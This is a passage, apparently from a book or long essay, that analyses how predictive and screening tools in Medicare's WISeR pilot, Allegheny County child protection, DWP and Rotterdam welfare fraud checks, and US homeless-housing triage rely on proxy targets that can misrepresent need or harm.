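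Even a recorded diagnosis is a proxy for disease, because some people who have the disease have not been diagnosed. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) compared models trained on recorded diagnoses with models trained on laboratory measurements. It measured how many people with undiagnosed disease each model would find by choosing 10 percent of participants for testing. For diabetes, training on measurements raised the share of undiagnosed non-white participants found from 32 to 89 percent but did not change the share for white participants. For anaemia, it raised the share of undiagnosed men found from 12 to 23 percent.

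These gains came with a lot of extra testing. The diabetes model selected 74 percent of non-white participants without a recorded diagnosis, up from 26 percent, and only about 3 percent of those selected had blood sugar in the diabetic range. So many false positives may be acceptable for a blood test but would be much harder to defend for a fraud investigation or a visit from child-protection staff. A model with a better target can therefore find more of the people an agency is looking for while increasing the burden of false positives on one group.

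### Medicare's WISeR pilot and payment from averted spending

A contract can also introduce a spending goal, even if no one trains a model to predict spending. On 1 January 2026, Medicare began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. WISeR screens individual requests for treatment against Medicare's coverage rules. It is not a triage model, because it does not rank patients by need, but the way the government pays the six technology companies that run it introduces a spending goal.

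Patients in those states now need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections in the spine. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls this one of the largest expansions of advance approval in traditional Medicare's history. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, wants to stop paying for services that are fraudulent, wasteful or of little value to patients. In its request for applications, CMS put waste at about a quarter of all US health spending.

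Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company earns a fee when it refuses a request that doesn't meet the coverage rules. CMS calculates the fee by taking the average Medicare spending on that service in the region and applying a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed. The terms list no fee for approving a request. The contractors that normally process Medicare claims, by contrast, receive the cost of their reviews whatever they decide.

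CMS requires a qualified clinician to confirm every refusal, and it audits the decisions. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like. The company pays for each new review but gets at most one fee per patient for each service, and it loses that fee if a patient or doctor wins an appeal. These safeguards give a company good reason to avoid refusals that somebody will contest.

These safeguards work less well when nobody challenges a wrongful refusal. Suppose, with invented figures, that the company earns $100 for each refusal and nothing for a correct approval, and that doctors or patients get one wrongful refusal in five overturned. The company then keeps $80 on average from each wrongful refusal. A correct approval is more profitable only if CMS's audits and quality adjustments cost the company more than that $80. The burden of catching wrongful refusals therefore falls on the auditors,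 and on patients who may be too ill or too old to appeal.

The early results were poor, although they don't show whether the fee was to blame. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued CMS for its records. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), the foundation's account of the first thousand or so pages, describes widespread delays and denials and reports of harm to patients. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) reports 5,944 denials and an 83-day wait. The pilot is meant to refuse some requests, so the number of denials doesn't show how many were wrong.

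*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes a second batch of records, which contains CMS's letters to the companies. Between January and March, CMS confronted four of the six. It told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, when the limit for a first decision was three. It told the Washington company that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance. Two companies replied, and largely blamed a rushed start. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. In Washington, 16 hospitals told their state association that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures that used to take about two weeks from start to finish.

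Bad preparation explains the backlogs more easily than greed does, since a company earns nothing from a request it hasn't decided. The questionable denials are more relevant evidence, and a useful test would compare how often appeals overturn refusals by these companies and by contractors who are reimbursed for their costs. The sums involved may also stay small for now. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* forecasts a modest effect in the first year, because relatively few patients use the services and most of the spending is on one of them, skin substitutes for wounds.

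Congress has not stopped the WISeR pilot. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that CMS should have submitted the pilot for congressional review before it took effect. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee had approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for the pilot, but the bill stalled. Congress instead passed a stopgap law that expires on 11 December 2026. Unless Congress intervenes, the pilot will continue until the end of 2031.

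### Removal from home as a stand-in for harm

Child protection records often lack the information an agency most wants. Since August 2016, hotline staff in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports to investigate. The tool covers what Pennsylvania calls general protective service referrals, which mostly involve neglect-type concerns rather than alleged abuse, and which the county may investigate or dismiss. These made up 79 percent of referrals in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019).

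When a call comes in, staff look up everyone named in it, and the system links their records from child welfare, health services, the courts and elsewhere. According to the department's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018), the first version then used more than 100 factors for each child in a logistic regression, a standard formula that turns weighted factors into a probability. It gave every child two scores from 1 to 20, one for the risk of entering foster care within two years if the county investigated, and one for the risk of being reported again within two years if it did not.

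The screener saw only the highest score. The department's methodology report for the second version, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), gives the example of an older child who scored 12 for placement and 15 for re-referral, and a younger child who scored 7 and 11. The screener would see 15, which reflected the older child's chance of being the subject of another phone call. The placement scores alone would have given 12.

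The county dropped the re-referral target in the second version, introduced in December 2018, because it had found that re-referral was less strongly linked to serious abuse and neglect, its main concern. The change makes sense because a second report may mean that a child is in danger, but it may also come from a hostile neighbour or a cautious teacher, whereas a removal requires a judge's order. The department's 2024 description of its predictive risk algorithms defines the target as safety problems so serious that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years of the report.

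A removal is therefore a sign of harm, but it is also a decision, which the county's own staff help to bring about. The two parts can be separated. For a family with a given set of records,

P(removal) = P(harm) × P(removal if harm) + P(no harm) × P(removal if no harm)

The county wants to know P(harm), the chance that the child will come to serious harm. The model estimates P(removal), which also depends on how investigators, lawyers and judges respond to that kind of family. Suppose two families each have a 10 percent chance of serious harm. For families like the first, courts remove the child in 50 percent of cases with serious harm and 2 percent of cases without, which gives a removal risk of 6.8 percent. The second family is poorer and better known to county offices. If the rates for families like the second are 80 and 6 percent, its removal risk is 13.4 percent. A model that estimated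 removal risk perfectly would give the second family almost twice the risk of the first, although the children are in equal danger.

Using the agency's later action as the target creates two further problems. Most removals follow an investigation, so a high score that prompts an investigation can help cause the removal it predicts. The county limited access to the score to trained staff who need it. This reduces the effect but can't eliminate it, because investigators find problems only in the families that screeners send to them. The target also has the flaw that Zhang and Coston describe, because a family that the county successfully helped looks safe in the data.

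### The county's case and the ethical review

County officials have been open about the gap. Asked about serious abuse and neglect, Erin Dalton, then a deputy director of the department, told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017), "There's not a perfect predictor to predict for that." Dalton said the researchers had built the best model they could from the county's data. Its stated aim was to make screening more accurate and consistent. Screeners were already permitted to look at the same records, but reading them all takes far longer than a call allows, and two screeners could reach different answers from the same file.

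Before launch, the county also commissioned an ethical review from two academics, Tim Dare in Auckland and Eileen Gambrill at Berkeley. The review appears with the county's reply in *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017). Dare and Gambrill's central argument is that screeners will decide which families to investigate with or without a model, and they make mistakes and have prejudices of their own. If a model makes fewer errors than they do, fewer families face needless investigation and fewer children go unprotected, so *not* using it raises ethical problems.

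Dare and Gambrill took the racial disparities in the data seriously. Black children in the county were almost three times as likely as white children to have some contact with the child welfare system, and the county's researchers had found that race affected decisions about referral and placement. Dare and Gambrill compared this with predictive policing, where a record of being stopped can lead to more stops. They thought the county's tool was different because a high score leads to a home visit that can correct the score, and to help if the family needs it. They judged the tool "ethically appropriate", provided that the county trained its staff, monitored the results, offered services that work and did not use the tool as a reason to cut resources.

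Existing practice is the right comparison, and critics who judge the model against a perfect screener miss this. But the review's argument about accuracy assumes that the model predicts the right thing. A tool that predicts removal better than a screener does may not predict harm better. The contrast with policing is also weaker than it looks, because an investigation can bring help but can also end in the removal that the model predicts, which many parents would regard as worse than a police search. Dare and Gambrill reviewed the planned first version, before the county made removal the only target.

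Later evidence partly supports the county. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared trends before and after the launch and found that the tool reduced racial disparities in screening, case openings and removals. Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool, which calls for some caution but does not justify dismissing the result. The finding suggests that screeners treated Black and white families more differently without a score than with one. It does not show whether the removals were justified, because a disparity can shrink while the standard for removal stays too low or too high for everyone.

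A Stanford University team evaluated the first version's impact for the county and found that accuracy may have fallen slightly for children whose cases screeners dismissed. The team counted a dismissal as accurate if nobody reported the child again within 60 days. The county later judged re-referral too weak a guide to serious harm to keep in the model, so this finding deserves little weight. It also shows how hard such a tool is to evaluate when every available measure is another proxy.

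The tool remains in use. The department's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, presents it as support for professional judgement and notes that the county has advised other places on similar models. The page describes the score as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". The county wants to know that likelihood, but the 2024 document gives a different target. Researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group have jointly audited the tool's design.

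### When a proxy replaces the objective

Every target in these examples is a proxy. A proxy is less defensible, and more likely to replace the objective, if the recorded outcome could improve while the people on the list were no better off. Medical spending can fall because patients are healthier or because they have given up trying to see a doctor. Removals can fall because fewer children come to harm or because judges have become more reluctant to order them. Blood sugar is a better target in this respect because it seldom falls from the diabetic range unless the patient's diabetes has improved or treatment is working.

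An agency can also take people with the same model score and compare them on a measure it does not control. Obermeyer and colleagues did this with blood tests. In child protection, the nearest equivalent would be hospital treatment for injuries, which caseworkers do not decide. This would only partly check a tool for neglect cases, because a hungry or unsupervised child may never be treated for an injury.

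How harshly to judge an agency depends heavily on whether it had a better target available. The hospital's own data contained a target that could be used to identify more avoidable spending and more illness than total cost. Before 2019, a health system could say it did not know this. One that still uses total cost to allocate extra care has either chosen to favour expensive patients over sick ones or not checked the alternatives. Allegheny County has a better excuse, since its record of harm is less complete than its record of removals, and it abandoned one target when the evidence for it proved weak. But it also owes families a stronger justification, because a wrongly high score can lead to an investigation, whereas the same error in a care programme leads to extra help from a nurse.

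A target can suit one use and not another. Predicted removals would be a sensible basis for deciding how many foster homes the county needs next year, just as predicted spending is a sensible basis for an insurer's reserves. Using the same number to measure how much danger a child is in requires a further argument, which is easy to overlook when the number is called the likelihood of harm. Parents who believe that label can only try to show that their own child is safe, whereas knowing that the score forecasts removal would let them ask why courts tend to remove children from families like theirs.

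## Welfare checks that look for overpayments

Welfare fraud models have much the same weakness as Allegheny County's tool, because they predict a decision by the agency's own staff. The agency's records show which claims staff checked and what they concluded, but not who committed fraud. Developers train the model on those conclusions, using features such as age, household and earnings. Staff then check the claims with the highest scores, and their findings become training data for the next version.

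What such a model learns depends on whom the agency checked before. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 claimants, and 5 percent of the people in each are committing fraud. Investigators have checked 400 people at random in the first district and found 20 frauds, and have checked 100 at random in the second and found 5. If the developers count everyone without a recorded fraud as honest, the fraud rates appear to be 2 percent and 0.5 percent, and the model will score the first district as four times as risky. Training only on the checked claims gives 5 percent for both and removes the error. But investigators seldom pick people at random. If they checked only suspicious-looking claims in one district and all kinds of claims in the other, the comparison would be wrong again. An agency can correct much of this error by checking some claims at random, since it then has results for people whom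 nobody suspected.

### Which errors count

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs most benefits in Great Britain. In 2024-25 it overpaid £9.5 billion and underpaid £4.9 billion, according to *DWP follow-up* (2026), an inquiry by the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who scrutinise government spending. *Report on Accounts* (2026), by the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits that spending for Parliament, breaks down the following year's errors by cause.

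| Error in 2025-26 | Amount | In the DWP's fraud and error statistics? |
|---|---|---|
| Overpayment, suspected fraud | £6.8 billion | Yes |
| Overpayment, claimant's mistake | £2.0 billion | Yes |
| Overpayment, official mistake | £1.1 billion | Yes |
| Underpayment, official mistake | £1.2 billion | Yes |
| Underpayment, claimant's mistake ("unfulfilled eligibility") | £3.7 billion | No, published separately |

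Three-quarters of the money that claimants miss out on is therefore outside the main statistics. The NAO treats it differently because a claimant has no legal right to a higher payment until they report the change that would justify it. American courts use the same idea of entitlement. In disability benefits, this means that the auditor counts an overpayment as irregular when a claimant doesn't report that their condition has improved, but regards the payment as regular when they don't report that it has worsened. For Personal Independence Payment, a benefit for disabled people, unfulfilled eligibility came to 3.3 percent of spending, or £950 million, while the DWP overpaid 2.3 percent.

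The labels also determine who is blamed for an overpayment. Since 2018-19, the NAO has objected to the DWP recording some overpayments as claimants' mistakes when the claimant failed to declare another benefit that the DWP itself was paying. A model trained to find claimants who make this mistake would help recover the money, but linking the DWP's own records would prevent the mistake.

The DWP's funding gives it a strong reason to search for overpayments. The NAO's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that the government has earmarked £6.7 billion for work on fraud and error between 2020-21 and 2028-29, expecting this work to reduce benefit spending. Official budget forecasts already include the savings. Paying claimants money they have missed increases spending, which works against the purpose of the funding. The NAO's report covers only overpayments.

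Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, accounted for £6.7 billion of overpayments in 2025-26, about two-thirds of the total. An agency with limited staff can reasonably look there first. Ignoring underpayments is harder to justify once a member of staff has a claim open.

### The Universal Credit advances model

A new claimant who can't wait for their first Universal Credit payment can ask for an advance of up to the full amount of that payment. The advance is more like an interest-free loan than extra benefit, although the government avoids the word "loan". The DWP usually deducts the money from later payments for up to 24 months, as a minister explained in UK Parliament's *House of Commons written question 27326* (2026).

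The DWP once required every claimant to attend an appointment, where staff verified their circumstances before paying an advance. It later allowed online applications, and *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) describes what followed. In 2020 the NAO reported about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims over the first year and a half, worth between £98 million and £147 million. The department responded with several new controls, including a machine-learning model. Trendall dates the model's launch to 2021, but the NAO dates it to May 2022.

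DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of how the tool works, describes a classifier trained on past requests for advances and their outcomes to estimate the probability that a new request is fraudulent. When the probability is above a threshold, the system pauses the payment and refers the request to a caseworker, who reviews the evidence and approves or declines the request. Caseworkers also receive a random control group of requests. They see no score and do not know whether the model made the referral. People whose requests are declined can appeal or apply again, and the refusal does not automatically end their Universal Credit claim.

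This design is careful in two ways. Caseworkers never see the score, so they can't defer to it, and the control group gives the DWP results for people the model would have let through. But if caseworkers tended to refuse honest people who were slow to find their documents, the model would learn to flag such people.

The department can use this tool only to find money it should not pay. A caseworker who reviews a flagged request can approve or refuse the advance, and neither decision would reveal that the claimant was entitled to more Universal Credit.

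The savings have been small. Sir Peter Schofield, the DWP's most senior civil servant, wrote to the Public Accounts Committee after a hearing in December 2025 that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). The NAO gives a figure of £4.4 million, or roughly £630 for each rejected request. In 2024-25, the DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £800 million, an average of about £570. The saving is therefore little more than the face value of the refused advances, and the refusals amount to fewer than two for every 1,000 advances paid.

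Nobody outside the DWP can say whether the model saves as much as it costs, and the DWP may not know either. It told the NAO that it could not separate the model's costs from its other spending on data analytics. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that the figures raised questions about whether the model was proportionate.

Schofield replied that the department's controls as a whole had prevented far more fraud than the model's direct savings suggest. This is plausible, since fraudsters may stop trying once a system becomes harder to cheat, and nobody would count the attempts they never made. The DWP estimated advances fraud at £20 million to £85 million in 2021-22 and at £0 to £60 million in 2024-25, but these ranges overlap so much that they are compatible with no fall. The DWP has no programme of random checks to measure how many requests are fraudulent,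 so it infers the amount from its wider fraud statistics. Even if fraud did fall by tens of millions, the model's direct savings of about £1.5 million a year could explain only a small part of that, so the fall would be better evidence for the other controls than for the model.

The DWP also says that the model is about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk. The effect on honest claimants depends on how often staff refuse requests in the control group and on how many requests the model flags, a figure that the department withholds. Two invented sets of refusal rates both fit the published claim. If staff refuse 1 percent of the control group and 3 percent of flagged requests, 7,000 refusals would require about 233,000 referrals, and the model would delay about 226,000 requests that staff later approve, or about 32 for each refusal. If staff refuse 8 percent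 of the control group and 24 percent of flagged requests, the same 7,000 refusals would require only about 29,000 referrals, and the model would delay about 22,000 requests that staff later approve, or about three for each refusal.

The DWP withholds such details under an exemption for information that could hamper crime prevention. That is a good reason to keep the model's inputs secret, but a yearly total of referrals seems unlikely to help anybody commit fraud.

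The DWP reports that flagged requests which staff later approved took a median of one day longer than requests the system approved automatically. A day matters to someone asking for an advance to buy food, and the median doesn't show how long the worst delays lasted. Claimants may also have to find and send further evidence. According to the department's own fairness analysis, this burden falls too often on older claimants and non-UK nationals.

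All these results cover the period up to March 2025, before the retraining the DWP promised in response to that analysis. The department has since written to the Public Accounts Committee about how effective the model is. Its *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) is dated 10 July, and the committee published it on 3 September.

### Reviews of people already receiving Universal Credit

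The advances model is a small part of the DWP's checking. In a much larger programme called Targeted Case Review, staff re-examine existing Universal Credit claims. The department has selected most of these claims with simple rules based on circumstances or behaviour that suggest a higher risk of error, and it adds some at random.

According to the NAO, a review agent then looks over the claim and gives the claimant two weeks to provide evidence, mostly online. After that, the agent interviews the claimant by telephone. If the payment is wrong, the department corrects it, and if the agent suspects fraud, the case goes to a counter-fraud team. Claimants who miss the deadline may have their payments suspended. Agents can send reminders, telephone people they are worried about before asking for evidence, or pause a review while someone is in hospital.

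Even with these safeguards, a review can be a serious burden. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) reports that the department repeatedly reviewed a woman's claim although it knew she had a history of suicidal thoughts. One case can't show how common such harm is. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson interviewed 22 claimants for *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (2026), the first empirical study of the programme, and they expect the programme to reach millions of people in the coming years. According to Stevens's *Risky business*, an article for welfare advisers, the DWP suspended some claimants' benefits for months under a separate scheme for claims flagged as a high fraud risk.

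A review can also benefit a claimant. *Targeted Case Review*, a guide from the advice charity Welfare Benefits Unit, tells people that the department may find it has been paying them too little. But the DWP judges the programme mainly by "savings", meaning past overpayments found plus an estimate of future overpayments prevented. An agent who discovers that somebody is owed £1,000, like claimant C in the five-claim example, adds nothing to that total. The agent may well correct the payment, but the department would still have little reason to change its selection rules to find more people like C.

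According to published figures, the DWP had reviewed 1.15 million claims by March 2025, saving an estimated £581 million at a cost of about £358 million, a net gain of £223 million. Roughly four-fifths of the reviews, or some 900,000, found nothing wrong, so the net gain was about £245 for each of these reviews. By this rough estimate, the programme did more harm than good over that period if a review caused the average claimant with a correct claim more than £245 worth of lost time, stress and late payments.

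That calculation is a little hard on the DWP, because the programme was still growing and the savings exclude any deterrent effect. It is also generous, because it counts money recovered from claimants as pure gain. The NAO, describing the department's assessment of new debt-recovery powers, notes that the government's gain and the debtor's loss cancel out in social value. A claimant on a low income who has to repay money they received through an honest mistake is still worse off, even if they were never entitled to it.

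It is also uncertain how well the selection rules work. Agents found errors in 20 percent of the claims they reviewed in 2024-25, below the 24 percent that the DWP expected. The department also found errors in 24 percent of a random sample of claims that it checked for its annual statistics. As the DWP points out, the rates for the reviews and the sample are not directly comparable, because the sample counts any error above 10p while the reviews are meant to find larger ones. The department says that targeting raises the rate at which it finds errors by about 12 percentage points. Outsiders could check that figure if the department published the results for the claims it picks at random within the review programme, where agents presumably apply the same definition of error.

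### The new test and the answer to Parliament

In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, and how many of those referrals staff had upheld. In a reply published as UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister gave no figures and said that the DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing an AI model to help choose claims for Targeted Case Review. The department said that staff would make all the decisions.

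Both statements can be true, because the DWP distinguishes a review from a fraud investigation. Staff conducting a review check whether a payment is right, while investigators look into suspected fraud, and the most serious cases can end in criminal penalties. A model that selects a claim for review sends it to an agent, and only the agent can send it on to investigators. The model's selection may therefore lead to an investigation even though the model did not refer the claim "directly".

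The distinction matters, since being asked for bank statements is much less serious than being suspected of a crime, though someone whose payment stops during a review may not much care that it isn't formally an investigation. But the distinction also left the MP's question unanswered. The DWP had already told another group of MPs that the advances model had led to about 7,000 refusals, and it calculates referral rates for its fairness analysis.

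As in the five-claim example, whose goals the new model serves will depend on whether its target is payment error in either direction or only the money saved. The department's other plans suggest that overpayments are the priority. In 2025 it had four more models in development, according to the NAO. Three were meant to find claimants who had not fully declared self-employed earnings, savings or a partner they lived with, which leads mainly to overpayments. The fourth was meant to detect and correct fraud and error in Universal Credit claims more generally, which could include underpayments.

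### Rotterdam's risk scores

Rotterdam's welfare office used a broader model that scored benefit recipients rather than single requests. The consulting firm Accenture built it, and the city began using it in 2018. According to *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025), the developers trained the model on known fraud cases, with 315 pieces of information about each person. The model gave each recipient a score between 0 and 1, and the city investigated roughly the highest-scoring 10 percent.

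The inputs included age, sex, neighbourhood, number of children, hobbies and psychological problems. Some came from caseworkers' subjective judgements in people's files, such as how well a person copes with pressure and setbacks. Caseworkers presumably write such notes to help people find work. Using the notes to estimate fraud risk means they can count against the claimant, and a claimant who knew this would have good reason to tell the caseworker less.

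van Schie and colleagues point out that the list lacked what one would expect to matter most, such as how much benefit a person had received and whether they met the conditions for it. It did include the number of days for which the city had excused a person from looking for work on medical grounds. This was the thirteenth most important input. By van Schie and colleagues' reading, several inputs of this kind raised the scores of people who had legitimate reasons for missing appointments or work. The city could thus grant someone an exemption and later treat them as more suspicious because of it.

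Journalists at Lighthouse Reports obtained enough information from the city to run the model themselves. They tested it on anonymised data about residents and varied combinations of characteristics to see how the scores changed. One of the highest-scoring profiles was a mother from outside the Netherlands who was struggling financially, and her score rose further if she was young and spoke little Dutch. Such tests can reveal much more than a list of inputs and their importance, which doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the score or how it interacts with others. The results do not show whether such women committed more fraud, because the scores may equally reflect whom the city had investigated in the past, as in the two-district example.

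In 2021 the city removed some inputs, including sex and several about language. It kept others that carry similar information, such as a mother's age when she had her first child, which the developers calculated only for women. Van Schie and colleagues describe the model as in use until about 2021, but also write that Rotterdam discontinued it in 2023, after the journalists published their findings.

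The model seems to have served the city badly as well. The journalists, citing Rotterdam's own audit documents, described its accuracy as little better than random sampling. If so, the city could have found nearly as much fraud by choosing claimants at random, which would also have spread the burden across all of them instead of placing it on similar people each time. An agency that wanted only to recover money would have had no reason to keep such a model, so Rotterdam's case is better evidence of poor testing than of a city putting savings ahead of its residents.

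### Can better targeting mean fewer checks?

An agency has a strong argument for using some kind of model. Fraud takes public money that could go to other people, and an agency that never checked would invite more of it. Random checks also burden innocent people, and checking everyone burdens them most. Before the DWP introduced its data-driven controls, every claimant had to attend an appointment to get an advance. Most honest claimants are probably better off with an online form and a small chance of a one-day delay.

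The gain from targeting can be large. Suppose fraud makes up 2 percent of all requests but 6 percent of the requests a model flags. To find 60 frauds by checking at random, staff would have to check 3,000 requests, of which 2,940 would be honest. With the model, they would check 1,000, of which 940 would be honest. That spares 2,000 honest people a check without letting more fraud through.

In a press release about Targeted Case Review, the DWP also argues that checks help the people it has overpaid, because overpayments can push claimants into debt. This is true, since a small monthly error can add up for years before the department asks for the money back. The claimant and the agency both gain from finding the error early, and would gain more from preventing it. The DWP told the NAO that Denmark uses around 100 machine-learning models against fraud, and that this is possible only because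 the Danish government first spent three to four years making its records accurate and compatible. Better records would also help an agency find people it underpays.

But targeting leads to fewer checks only if the agency decides to stop once it has found a certain amount of fraud. If it has a fixed number of staff, it makes the same number of checks and finds more fraud. If better results help it win more money for staff, it may make more checks. The DWP's review programme grew from 25,000 claims in 2022-23 to 924,000 in 2024-25, while the share with errors fell from 32 to 20 percent, as one would expect if the department checked the riskiest claims first. The programme's savings target also rose, from £2 billion by 2026-27 to £13.6 billion by March 2030. This doesn't make the extra reviews wrong, but it weakens the claim that honest people can expect fewer of them.

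To test the agency's case, outsiders would need to know how many people each tool flags, how many of them turn out to have done nothing wrong, and how long the slowest tenth of them wait. They would also need to know what each tool costs to run and how much staff find and pay out in underpayments. For the advances model, a random sample of requests large enough to measure fraud would show whether the controls have reduced it.

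The DWP already has much of the data it needs to test more directly what it is searching for in Universal Credit reviews. DWP's *Background information and methodology note unfulfilled eligibility in the benefit system* explains that specially trained staff review a random sample of claims each year to estimate how much money claimants miss out on. The department also samples claims at random to estimate overpayments. It could apply its selection rules, or the new model, to the sampled claims and see how much of each kind of error they pick out. Suppose the highest-scoring tenth of claims contained 40 percent of the overpaid money but only 3 percent of the money claimants were missing out on. The tool would then serve to recover money, even if the department described it as a check that people receive the right amount. That description would be fair if the top tenth contained 30 percent of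 each.

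## Ranking homeless people for scarce housing

Unlike honest benefit claimants, who would rather not be flagged by a fraud model, homeless people in the United States benefit from a high score, because the agencies that rank them generally offer homes to the highest scorers first. If the score comes from a questionnaire, applicants and their caseworkers supply the answers, so they have some influence over the ranking.

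American housing projects used to fill a vacancy with whoever came first or with somebody their staff already knew (Hilton Foundation, 2015). Coordinated entry replaces this with a single queue. All the agencies in an area assess people in the same way and refer them to housing in an agreed order. Since 2012, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has required communities that take its funding to use coordinated entry, according to CESTTRR's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023), the report of a three-year research project in Los Angeles. HUD also requires these communities to put the most vulnerable people first, but they can choose how to measure vulnerability. Austin, for instance, uses its own form (Austin/Travis County Homelessness Response System, *Coordinated Assessment Policy*, 2021).

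Los Angeles had about 69,000 homeless people on any given day in 2022. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of 1,584 households that agencies in St. Louis assessed between 2021 and 2024. Only 287, or 18 percent, received one of the more intensive kinds of housing help.

In Los Angeles, staff called matchers look for a tenant whenever a home becomes vacant. "We filter our 17s, our 16s, and 15s," one of them told The Markup (*L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing*, 2023). The matchers then go down the list until they find someone who meets the building's conditions, such as being a veteran or over 65.

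### The VI-SPDAT questionnaire

Those numbers came from the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), which the consulting groups OrgCode and Community Solutions created in 2013. More than a quarter of the roughly 400 regional bodies that coordinate homeless services in the United States reported using it. The version for single adults has 35 questions, and the versions for young people and families are longer. A case manager asks where the person sleeps, how long they have been without stable housing, and how often they have been in an ambulance, a hospital or a jail. Other questions cover self-harm, drug use, debts, being attacked, and whether the person has planned activities that make them happy.

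The answers add up to a score between 0 and 17. For example, four or more ambulance rides or police contacts in six months add one point. The standard adult form recommends no housing help for a score of 3 or less, and an assessment for rapid rehousing, which is short-term help with rent, for a score of 4 to 7. For a score of 8 or more, it recommends an assessment for permanent supportive housing, a subsidised home with services attached. Because the form adds up many kinds of trouble, one overwhelming problem may count for little. A manager at a Los Angeles charity described a client with terminal cancer who had not been homeless for long and so might not have scored highly.

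The score also depends on what people are willing to tell a stranger. Chantel Jones, who lived in a shelter on Los Angeles's Skid Row, scored too low for housing the first time. Later she answered the questions again with a case manager she trusted, said more about her drinking and mental health, and scored higher. About a year after that, she moved into a studio apartment. Case managers had instructions not to volunteer the score or explain the scoring, so that people would not feel reduced to numbers. But applicants who don't know that admitting a drug problem raises their priority have good reason to hide it, since the admission could count against them with a landlord or the police.

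Some caseworkers have the opposite effect. The matcher who starts with the 17s also told The Markup that certain case managers were "notorious for everybody on their caseload being a 17". Coaching can be hard to distinguish from good practice. One worker told the CESTTRR researchers that when the agency wanted to help a client raise their score, the worker would explain the questions a week or two ahead so the client could prepare. This may correct an answer that was too guarded the first time, or it may inflate the score and put the client ahead of someone whose caseworker follows the instructions. Either way, a person's place in the queue depends partly on who fills in the form with them.

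### How well the scores measured vulnerability

Communities adopted the VI-SPDAT before anyone had tested it much. According to The Markup's *How We Investigated L.A.'s Homelessness Scoring System* (2023), HUD listed it in a 2015 report as one way to meet the federal rule but noted that the evidence was limited. In a 2018 study, total scores did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services.

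The CESTTRR researchers ran a much larger test on 71,747 assessments of 54,543 people in Los Angeles. They linked each assessment to county records for the following two years and looked for "adverse events": emergency or inpatient care at county hospitals, psychiatric crisis care, jail bookings or probation, diagnoses of substance use disorder, and deaths. They measured accuracy as the probability that a person who later had such an event had scored higher than a person who did not. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect tool would give 1. The VI-SPDAT was not much better than random guessing, although the researchers thought it might still be better than having staff decide without a tool.

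The Markup analysed more than 130,000 Los Angeles surveys and found that white people reached the highest-priority group more often than Black people every year. In 2021, 67 percent of white people under 25 reached it, compared with 56 percent of Latino and 46 percent of Black people. Among older adults, the figures were 39, 35 and 33 percent. These gaps don't prove bias, because the groups may have faced different levels of danger. But the CESTTRR researchers found that Black and Latino clients generally scored lower than white clients even when they were more likely to have an adverse event later.

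That result is stronger evidence, though it depends on how accurate the records are. If police book Black people more readily for the same conduct, bookings will overstate how much more danger they are in. The effect of the scores on who got a home is also uncertain. A 2018 report by the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA), the joint city and county agency, found Black people slightly over-represented in its permanent housing programmes. The data The Markup obtained didn't separate people housed by the system from people who had found a home themselves.

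The VI-SPDAT's makers had begun to distance themselves from it by then. In 2016 Community Solutions warned of a "Robot Trap", the belief that a score could replace human judgement about housing. In December 2020 OrgCode told communities to phase out the questionnaire. According to the CESTTRR report, OrgCode's reasons included that staff weren't using the questionnaire as intended, and OrgCode also raised concerns about racial equity. OrgCode added that arguing over the tool distracted from housing people.

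### What Los Angeles uses now

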